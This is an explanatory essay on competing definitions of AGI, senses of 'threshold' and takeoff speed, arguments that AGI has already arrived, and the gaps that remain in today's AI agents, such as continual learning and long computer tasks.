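# Is there a definable threshold between today's AI agents and AGI, and would progress past it be rapid?

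## What do an agent, AGI and a threshold mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with roughly the breadth and level of ability of a human. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one kind of task, such as playing chess. For most of the term's history, AGI was the distant goal of a small group of researchers. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, brought that goal closer, as did AI agents, which use these models to carry out tasks with many steps. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Some researchers agree with him, while others think today's systems lack essential abilities or doubt that there is any threshold to cross.

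A second dispute is whether AI would improve much faster once it had reached the human level. People often confuse the two disputes, but an answer to one does not settle the other. Progress beyond AGI could be very fast or slow, whether the boundary is sharp or vague.

### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model only takes in text as tokens (numbers that stand for words or parts of words) and generates more tokens. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and feeds results back to it. An AI agent is a model and a harness running in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by OpenAI engineer Bolin, describes the loop inside Codex, the company's programming agent.

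ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the bug in the auth module", the part of a program that handles logins. The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, the rules on which folders the agent may change, and the folder it is working in, with the user's request at the end. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a tool call, using structured text that contains the name of a tool and a command, such as one that prints the contents of the login file. The harness, not the model, runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

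On the next pass the prompt contains the code, and the model requests to run the existing tests. The harness runs them and adds the list of failures to the prompt. The model then proposes an edit, the harness changes the file, and a second test run shows whether the edit worked. In ByteByteGo's version, a linter (a program that checks code for likely mistakes) finds another error, so the agent fixes it and reruns the tests. The loop ends when the model's reply contains only a message to the user and no tool call. By then, the changed code the user wanted is already on the machine.

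Codex sends the whole conversation history with every request to the model, but each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one user request, which can fill the window, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items once it passes a set length. None of this changes the model. Whatever an agent learns while fixing one bug stays in the prompt or in files, and the next conversation starts without it unless the harness puts it back. The basic loop is therefore not continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after training. A claim about what "AI" can do is also usually a claim about a model in a particular harness, and the same model may do better or worse in another.

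### Where the term AGI comes from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which considered how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would affect the balance of power between states. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle, and he considered consciousness irrelevant to these tasks. He also thought AI would probably develop through unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence.

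The name spread by another route. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The editors rejected "strong AI" partly because it implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed an unfair description of a chess computer like Deep Blue, and partly because the philosopher John Searle had already given the term a meaning related to whether machines have minds.

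Goertzel had reservations about the word "general" too. No real system is totally general, since each will be better at some problems than at others, so he treats generality as a matter of degree, separate from how intelligent a system is. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, illustrates the difference with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The early AGI researchers expected superintelligence to come after AGI and had a separate name for it. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AGI exists even if they agree on all the facts about the systems.

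### Four families of definition

Most definitions in use compare AI with human cognition. Google DeepMind's version, which Fletcher and Khan (2026) quote in *Pathways to AGI*, is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", while Microsoft has described a common view that AGI must match people at all tasks. Fletcher and Khan point out that the human in the comparison could be the best performer at each task, an average or someone picked at random. The choice matters because a system could be better than a random adult at nearly every written task and worse than a specialist at most of them. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter avoided the problem by defining intelligence without reference to humans, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up the agent's expected success over all computable environments, with more weight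 on the simpler ones. It gives a score on a continuous scale, with no value marked as the point where general intelligence begins.

A second family of definitions is based on work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is demanding in that it excludes systems that need step-by-step guidance or only equal human workers. It is also loose, because "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and the charter does not specify whether physical work counts. OpenAI has not kept to this definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which belongs with the cognitive definitions. By 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published new principles with less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

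The economic approach is older than OpenAI. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* recounts that the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. In a related test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI agent passes for a given job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann sets the threshold at half of all jobs, weighted by money. Both measures rise gradually, and one half and two thirds would both be reasonable thresholds.

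François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. He argues that skill itself is the wrong measure because developers can raise performance on any known task with enough data or special preparation, and the result then says little about how the system would handle a task nobody prepared it for. If two systems reach the same score at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after a million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. The AI researcher Pei Wang similarly defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

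The fourth family of definitions is based on effects on the world. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to build the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, prefers the term "transformative AI", for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a system might lack many human abilities. But the definition depends as much on how society responds as on the system, so observers might be able to apply it only years afterwards.

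These families of definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. An agent that did most office work well after enormous training, but could not learn an unfamiliar trade, would come close to meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter but fall well short by Chollet's measure. Scores from schemes that try to measure AGI also depend on which kind of definition they use.

### Three senses of threshold

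Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expects a messy series of incremental improvements that gradually blurs the line between narrow AI and AGI. In the next sentence he writes of machines crossing "the threshold of AGI", which many experts think would set off an accelerating process. These two statements are consistent as long as "threshold" can mean different things, and it has at least three meanings in this debate.

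A threshold can mean the point at which a word starts to apply. The clearest case is the contract between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, under which Microsoft would not benefit from AGI once OpenAI had built it. Leaked documents, which Fletcher and Khan discuss, showed that the two companies had tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Passing that figure might have changed a good deal legally, but it would not have made any model more able or started a new process of improvement. Siegler reports that in September 2026 Brockman said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", so people can evidently use the term without such a threshold.

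A threshold set by convention may still be useful. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before they built more powerful systems, and one proposed yardstick is perplexity, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. It is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a model that gives each of them a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Any perplexity threshold would be a convention, like a speed limit, and would not need to coincide with a sudden change in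 the models.

A threshold can also mean a discontinuity, which is a jump in measured ability far larger than the earlier trend predicts. Years of earlier progress are a convenient measure of its size. If chess engines had long gained 50 rating points a year and a new engine added 500 in one release, that would be ten years of progress at once. The engine would still play only chess, so nobody would call it AGI, and it would not help design its successor.

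The remaining sense is a tipping point, after which progress becomes self-accelerating. Gubrud described it in 1997: AI systems with human-level knowledge and reasoning could take part in their own improvement and produce "an explosion of intelligence". The current term is "intelligence explosion", meaning accelerating progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. It requires neither AGI nor a sudden jump in ability. For example, an agent could be excellent at AI research and poor at most other work. Its contribution could grow a little each month until each round of improvement led to a slightly larger one, instead of a slightly smaller one as before. Measured ability would not jump on the day this changed, and the acceleration would become visible only later. The agent would still not be AGI by the charter's definition when it passed this point.

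The newsletter jasmi.news is sceptical of tipping-point talk in general. It compares it with the debate on climate change, where there are several regional tipping points and scientists cannot predict exactly where they lie. The comparison is a good argument against expecting a single date, but a weaker one against the possibility of feedback, which the newsletter doubts because research also takes time, collaboration and physical resources.

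### Takeoff: speed and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, and its speed is how long this takes. "Fast" may mean days to one writer and a few years to another, so a figure is more informative. Continuity is a separate property. A takeoff is continuous if ability rises without large breaks, however steeply, and discontinuous if a large part of the gain arrives in a jump. Fast and slow takeoffs can each be continuous or discontinuous, as the invented cases below illustrate.

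| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous** | A measure of ability doubles every month for a year, a gain of about 4,000 times | The same measure doubles every five years, so that a gain of about 1,000 times takes half a century |
| **Discontinuous** | One new method takes AI from human level to far beyond it within a week | One new method brings ten years' worth of progress at once, and the rest of the way takes decades at the old pace |

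Progress can be continuous and still fast, although "continuous" sounds like "gradual". If AI capability on some scale doubled every month, the growth rate would never jump. But a government that reviewed its rules once a year would find systems thousands of times further along the scale than at its last review. Whether progress looks smooth therefore depends partly on how often people measure it, and those who see only the yearly figures may report a jump where the developers saw steady growth.

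A vague definition of AGI also makes the start of a takeoff vague, which matters more the faster the takeoff is. If observers disagree by two years about when AI reached the human level, they would still describe a thirty-year takeoff in much the same way. But if the takeoff lasted six months, some would date the human level to well before the rapid change and others to well after it.

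## Why do some people say AGI is already here?

People who say AGI has arrived mostly rely on one of two arguments. Some compare current language models with an individual human and conclude that the models meet any fair standard that the human meets. Others point to agents, which can now keep working at a task until they solve it. Company leaders have also claimed that AGI has arrived, but with much less argument.

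The claim is older than the current models. In March 2023 researchers at Microsoft described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as an early and still incomplete version of AGI. Some enthusiasts made similar claims that spring about AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop and let it set its own subtasks. By early 2026 several writers were willing to say that AGI had arrived, without calling it incomplete.

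### An individual human as the standard

The most systematic version of the comparison with humans appeared in the journal *Nature* in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered their own question with a yes. Chen is a philosopher of science and Belkin works on the theory of machine learning. Their co-authors are Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, reports that the four had debated the matter over the past year. The premises of their argument are roughly these:

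1. General intelligence means sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth is ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth is strong performance within them. Humans are the standard cases that show how much is sufficient.
2. No individual human masters all of these domains or can do every cognitive task.
3. Nobody demands perfection of a person before calling that person generally intelligent, so it is unfair to demand it of a machine.
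4. Current language models have breadth and depth comparable to those of individual humans.

Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

The second and third premises are meant to prevent a common mistake. A critic can always name something a model does badly and a human does well, then pick a different human for the next task. The aerospace engineer Karthik Duraisamy, who discusses the comment in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, calls this a trap in the phrase "almost all tasks a human can do", because the human easily becomes a composite of the best person at each task, a standard no actual person would meet. Chen and colleagues make the same point by noting that nobody expects physicists to match Einstein.

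Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence for the fourth premise. The lowest, which they call the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a human and a machine and has to say which is which. In March 2025, another group at the University of California San Diego found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues think the best models meet both sets of requirements. They do not require the top tier, revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, because few humans reach it.

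That tier may not stay empty for long. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out on September 10 that the proof came from an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra and still needed independent scrutiny.

Chen and colleagues also reply to several objections. Language models hallucinate, presenting false information as fact, but people have false memories and cognitive biases. The models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. (Hawking grew up with a working body, so his case shows only that intelligence doesn't require much movement once it has developed.) They leave profitability, speed and autonomy out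 of their definition of intelligence, though they say the first two may result from it.

The second and third premises are hard to deny, and the first is a reasonable definition of the cognitive kind. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, whose comparison is complicated by the fact that a person's gaps and a model's gaps are of different kinds. An accountant who speaks no Portuguese could learn it in a few years. This capacity to fill gaps is a large part of why people call humans generally intelligent, given how little each of them knows. A model that fails at a task usually keeps failing until its developers retrain it or a harness supplies what is missing. Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders demand instant learning from AI, and they are right that nobody expects it of a person. But people do expect one another to learn eventually. The objection that models lack slow,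 lasting learning therefore does not hold them to a standard of perfection, and the third premise does not answer it.

Using an individual as the standard is also open to dispute. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and does not operate mainly in isolated people. If this is right, matching one person is a smaller achievement than it sounds, since that person relies on colleagues, institutions and inherited knowledge. But a standard that a single human fails cannot be a test of *human-level* intelligence in the ordinary sense. The paper's argument seems more relevant to claims that AI will soon surpass humanity than to whether a model is as generally intelligent as, say, a physics teacher.

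### Generality, and the argument from agents

In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (Sloan, 2026), the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan reaches the same conclusion by taking the word "general" at its plain meaning. Earlier landmark systems, such as AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, did only what their developers had trained them to do. Language models, by contrast, could do a huge range of things that nobody had specifically trained them to do, which surprised even their makers. Sloan dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers published their paper on the language model GPT-3. He says GPT-3 did better on many language tasks than models trained only for those tasks.

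Sloan supports this by imagining that a visitor from 2026 had shown the GPT-3 researchers today's models on a laptop, just after they published their paper. He has no doubt that they would have called these models AGI. He suspects that people in the industry now hesitate because they feel that more should have changed by now, and perhaps also because a goal that keeps receding helps them raise money. His own declaration is partly tactical, because once the companies have to admit that they have built AGI, they can no longer promise that it will bring utopia, and people can judge the technology that exists.

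Sloan concedes that the models have severe limitations. He distinguishes their "immediate generality" from the "eventual generality" of a diligent human, who will in time solve a puzzle nobody has seen before. This gap is close to the weakness in the fourth premise of the *Nature* comment, but Sloan thinks the models still count as AGI. His rule is that anyone who has started to distinguish kinds of generality is already dealing with AGI. That rule is too permissive, because Chollet's definition, based on efficient learning, depends on such a distinction, and merely stating it would concede that AGI is already here.

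Some people say AGI is already here because agents are persistent as well as general. Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and divides this ability into knowledge, reasoning and iteration. A model gets knowledge from its initial training on text, and it reasons by doing more computation before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 did from late 2024. Agents add iteration by running their loop for long periods. A person who can figure things out has the same three ingredients, so the firm calls agents that work for long periods "functionally AGI".

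Its main example is a company founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with outside software developers. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn, but these do not show who is good at the work. It then searches recorded conference talks and finds more than 50 speakers, about a dozen of whom have an active following on Twitter. It narrows these to three who have been posting less lately, which can be a sign that they are losing interest in their current job. One has just taken a new job and another runs a newly funded company. The agent drafts an email to the third, 31 minutes after the request.

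This is much closer to how a person solves a problem than a single chatbot reply would be. But the example also shows a weakness in the argument, because it ends with a draft email and the reader never learns whether the candidate was any good or wanted the job. A coding agent can check its work by running tests, but no comparable test exists for a hunch about somebody's career, and an agent that iterates without good feedback may only become surer of a mistake. Sequoia admits that agents "sometimes charge confidently down exactly the wrong path" and says they can work reliably for about 30 minutes. Sequoia is also an investor, as the article stresses, and a venture capital firm benefits if buyers come to think of agents as colleagues they can hire. The article also advises founders on how to package and sell agents' work.

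*AGI is Here*, a late February 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, judges current models against four criteria. The discussion identifies the writer as Gordon, who had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 for about two weeks. He based the criteria on what he tried to recall he would have expected of AGI in 2018: an AI should be able to think and reason in new ways, plan, achieve goals (including intermediate goals it sets itself), and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. He considers the first three plainly met. As a counterexample to the fourth, he notes that neither model can make a peanut butter sandwich. He blames the harness for this and expects that current models could make one after a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics.

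Gordon calls the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI just general enough for the label to be reasonable. He admits that it lacks continual learning, full perception and a robot body, which many people consider part of AGI. Commenters objected that he mostly used the models for programming, where they are strongest, and that they are much less competent elsewhere. One proposed a stricter test, which would count an AI as narrow if it could not do even one computer task that a typical human can. Gordon told another critic that he was not trying to make a rigorous argument. He was alarmed and hoped the announcement would persuade people to support a pause in AI development.

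The sandwich example leaves it unclear whether "AGI" refers to the model alone or to the model with its harness. Today's system cannot make a sandwich if the harness counts as part of it, and if only the model counts, the claim is a prediction about what the model could do in a harness nobody has built yet. Duraisamy avoids this problem by judging models together with the tools, memory and checks around them, since that is how people use them. He accepts only a qualified label, "jagged/operational" AGI, for systems that match experts on some cognitive tasks and fail at others. He thinks AGI without the qualification is not far away.

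### What Brockman and Huang said about GPT-6 Astra

Brockman was more cautious in an interview that R&D World reported in spring 2026, when he put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and expected the rest within a couple of years. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, he told reporters that people might look back on this model as the arrival of AGI (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He added "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler). A few days later he wrote that the AGI era was beginning, whether one dated it to "this model, the last one, or the next one" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen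 Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

It is unclear whether he had a definition in mind. Constantin places his remarks alongside OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans", but AGI Society found that he did not specify a definition, test or level of evidence. His own company was divided over the term. Days before the launch, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

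Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on September 6 that "AGI has arrived", and he noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he gave no definition either. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

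In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI, which he defined as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He had in mind an agent whose app went viral briefly and then faded, and he put the odds that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero. On an August earnings call, he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. AGI limited to certain tasks is hard to distinguish from narrow AI. When Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, he no longer included the March definition, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

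Both men have money at stake. OpenAI sells access to Astra, and a buyer may pay more for AGI than for a somewhat better model. Nvidia sells the chips, and The Next Web reports that it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question by corporate fiat. A financial interest does not make a claim false, but a reader who does not know what the speaker means by AGI cannot check the claim and can only trust or distrust the speaker. The two declarations add very little to the arguments by Chen and colleagues or by Sloan.

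### Does the argument confuse behaviour with thought?

Many critics of the *Nature* comment accept that the models perform well but deny that this amounts to intelligence. In Feser (2026), *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser argues that the comment's definition of general intelligence is circular because it relies on the word "cognitive", which commonly means "requiring intelligence". He also finds the definition too broad. Because it is based on performance, it includes anything that merely imitates intelligence, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would include pyrite. For Feser, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one to another. He thinks computers only process symbols according to their physical properties, without access to their meaning. He compares them to stage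 magicians, whose methods could never produce real magic however good their tricks became.

The charge of circularity is the easier one to answer, because Chen and colleagues can replace "cognitive" with a list of tasks, such as proving theorems, diagnosing faults and translating contracts, and let people check the performance of each. The magic analogy works best where an imitation lacks the effect of the real thing, as when a magician pretends to saw an assistant in half. A program that "pretends" to repair a login page still produces a working page. One of Feser's readers commented under his post that if computers could do any human job or make major discoveries unaided, the consequences would be massive whether or not the intelligence was real. Another asked whether Feser's view ruled out any specific behaviour. If it rules out none, it is compatible with AGI on every definition that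 refers only to ability.

Salvaggio partly accepts this in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026). He grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can, because code either runs or does not. But he denies that this holds for all uses of language. A model can write about police violence without having been hit by a baton, and it can produce consoling words without anyone being there to console. Such words are valuable partly because of who says them. This limits what a model can replace, but it is less obviously a limit on intelligence, since a brilliant person who has never met the police could not give that testimony either.

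Salvaggio also argues that engineers design language models to look intelligent to people who judge by behaviour, so it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. This objection is stronger than the one about inner thought because it applies to the evidence. Like Chollet's complaint about preparation for known tasks, it implies that an olympiad gold medal is weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a teenager. Developers could answer Salvaggio's objection, without settling what thought is, by showing that a model does well on tasks they could not have prepared it for.

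The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci objected in *Nature* that the comment by Chen and colleagues treats humans and models as equally mysterious black boxes (Vannacci, 2026, *AI and the human mind*). People do not fully understand how human minds work, but they know that a language model is produced by statistical optimisation to predict tokens. He argues that this mechanism explains a model's behaviour without any appeal to intelligence, and that evidence for AGI would have to be behaviour the mechanism cannot explain.

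Vannacci's standard seems impossible for any machine to meet once its makers know how it works. It would also rule out people if neuroscientists one day explained human reasoning completely, because their explanation would not need to mention intelligence. Yet nobody would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. Vannacci could reply that humans are intelligent by definition, since the concept comes from them, but then a language model's known mechanism is no longer what disqualifies it. That mechanism is also a less complete explanation than he suggests. Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says that researchers do not know why these systems succeeded and have no detailed account of how their abilities emerged.

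None of this shows that models understand anything. Someone who thinks intelligence requires a grasp of meaning can consistently hold that today's models aren't intelligent and that no future agent of the same kind will be. But most definitions of AGI, including Gubrud's, use a different concept of intelligence. The objection that this confuses behaviour with thought is therefore a good reply to anyone who infers that Astra has a mind, but a weak reply to the claim that Astra is AGI in the sense of ability.

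### Has someone moved the goalposts?

Critics accuse people who declare AGI of lowering the bar, and some of those people say the critics keep raising it. The consultancy Forrester makes the second accusation in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester notes that Marcus helped develop a published definition of AGI but answered Huang with ten requirements from a bet, several of which, it says, look more like superintelligence. Marcus had drawn up the list with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and AGI Society reports that they treated success on eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. By Marcus's own count, Astra meets one or two.

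Forrester has a point about some of the tasks. One is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few well-educated adults could do, so it judges AI against the composite human that Chen and colleagues warn against. Another is to master a new video game within hours, which many teenagers can do, so Marcus can reasonably keep it. Marcus also didn't invent the list to exclude Astra, since the bet was made before the model existed.

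Standards that people set before the current systems existed are a fairer test of whether the bar has moved. Sloan's laptop and Gordon's four criteria do not quite qualify, because both men reconstructed in 2026 what somebody would have said years earlier. The standards written down at the time suggest that the bar has moved both up and down. Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950, and machines now pass versions of it, so anyone who once accepted that test and now rejects it has raised the bar. But Gubrud's definition and OpenAI's charter both refer to work, and the charter requires systems that are highly autonomous and *outperform* humans at most of it. The *Nature* comment sets a lower bar than the charter, because it requires only ability comparable to a human's and leaves out both autonomy and jobs.

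The difference in autonomy is large in practice. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to sit there "babysitting it for three hours". Such a system could meet the comment's definition but not the charter's.

Chen and colleagues use a modest definition of AGI, which is fair because they state it, but readers who keep the label and forget the definition can be misled. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that their comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind superintelligence and science-fiction robots, even though Chen and colleagues distinguish the two. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense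 and no in another. That seems right, and it means that people who say AGI is here communicate little until they say which sense they mean.

### What follows if AGI is here

Chen and colleagues argue that AGI is already here on grounds of breadth, depth and fairness to machines. None of their premises concerns the speed of progress or the ability to do AI research. Their top tier, which includes revolutionary discoveries, would bear on those questions, but they explicitly say that AGI does not require it. Even if they are right, their argument gives no reason to expect an intelligence explosion or to rule one out.

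Sloan dates the arrival of AGI to GPT-3 in 2020 and says it was "like crossing into another state without noticing the sign". If he is right, the arrival of a system that met his definition did not cause any later change in the pace of AI progress. One of Gordon's commenters argued that the better way to alarm people about AI is to show them what it could do three years ago, last year and last month, because those facts don't depend on what anyone counts as AGI.

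Financial markets offer a rough check on whether investors expect the systems some people call AGI to transform the economy soon. Halperin looks at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and will lend only at higher rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real rates. These have climbed three to four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to spending on data centres, but they hardly moved when Astra was released. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. Investors may be wrong, and bond yields depend on much besides AI, but yields should have risen if each release had persuaded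 investors that explosive growth was close.

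## What do today's agents still fail at?

Many people who deny that AGI has arrived point to things a capable adult can do and an agent cannot. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sets one of the most demanding standards. He defines AGI as a combination of chips, algorithms and perhaps remotely controlled robots that can do, without supervision, what ambitious adults do. His examples are "founding and running new companies", research and development, learning new skills, and operating an unfamiliar robot after very little practice. Few adults could do everything on this list, so his standard partly relies on the composite human that Chen and colleagues warned against. But most people can learn a new job, finish a long piece of work, decide for themselves what to do next, and use their hands, and critics say agents can do none of these things.

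### Learning that lasts

An AI system can keep new information in its weights, its context or its files. Weights are the billions of numbers in a model that determine which token it generates. During training, a program adjusts the weights slightly, over a huge number of examples, to bring the model's output closer to the desired output. What the model learns this way affects everything it does afterwards. Developers then freeze the weights and serve the same model to all their users. They could keep training it on each customer's work, but new training tends to damage old skills because the same weights support both, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Separate training for every customer would also be expensive, and a mistaken lesson would be hard to find and remove because it would be spread across the weights.

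Agents such as Codex can keep notes in their context and in files, but this doesn't change the model's weights. A model can follow a rule or imitate an example it first saw in its prompt, but only while the text stays there. An agent can also keep instructions for recurring tasks or a small program in files for later sessions, but it still has to open the right file at the right time.

For facts and procedures, notes and files are a good substitute for changing the weights. If an agent that manages a café learns that the bakery takes orders until four o'clock, it can record this permanently in one line of a file. A saved program is better still, because it works the same way every time. But people also learn things they cannot put into words. Someone who transcribes music for six months starts to hear intervals she used to miss, and reading her notes would not teach a colleague to hear them.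 A file about intervals also won't help an agent much if its model can't recognize them, because notes mostly help a model use abilities it already has.

How much this matters in practice is less clear than it seemed a year ago. In his July 2026 review of the year's evidence, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin recalls that a series of interviews in 2025 had popularised the view that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually or improved in some other major way. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and by December tens of thousands of programmers were delegating substantial projects to it. Wiblin saw "literally no progress" on continual learning in the meantime. He thinks more data, computing power and training had made mistakes rare enough for programmers to delegate this work.

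Agents can therefore be very useful without continual learning, but their success at programming is weak evidence that they could hold a whole job without it. A programming task usually comes with the existing code, its documentation and a set of tests, so a newcomer can read most of what it needs to know. In many other jobs, the staff have that knowledge but have not written it down. Developers release better models every few months, but a new model will lack what one company's agent found out earlier unless somebody recorded it.

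### Long tasks and untidy ones

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and cannot undo a mistake. Its chance of completing an *n*-step task is then *pⁿ*. Over 318 steps, an agent that is 99% reliable per step finishes only 4% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable finishes 73% of the time. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used a similar formula to argue that language models cannot stay correct for long. But the formula also implies that a small gain in reliability can suddenly make agents useful, and it underestimates the success rate of any agent that notices and corrects its mistakes.

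The figure of 318 is the average number of tool calls per task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents use a computer. It has 108 tasks involving office programs, files and websites, such as helping someone to fill out an application for a student visa. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task, and graders check the result against an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints. An agent fully completes a task only if it passes all of them. Its partial credit is the average share of checkpoints it passes. The tracker Steel.dev listed these results, among others, on November 27, 2026:

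| System | Who ran the test | Tasks fully completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Its developer, Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | A co-author of the benchmark | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Simular Sai | Its developer, also a co-author | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A co-author of the benchmark | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
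| GPT-5.5 | The benchmark's authors | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading, so the figure is not comparable with other scores. Steel.dev has only a partial score from OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% on a subset of the tasks.

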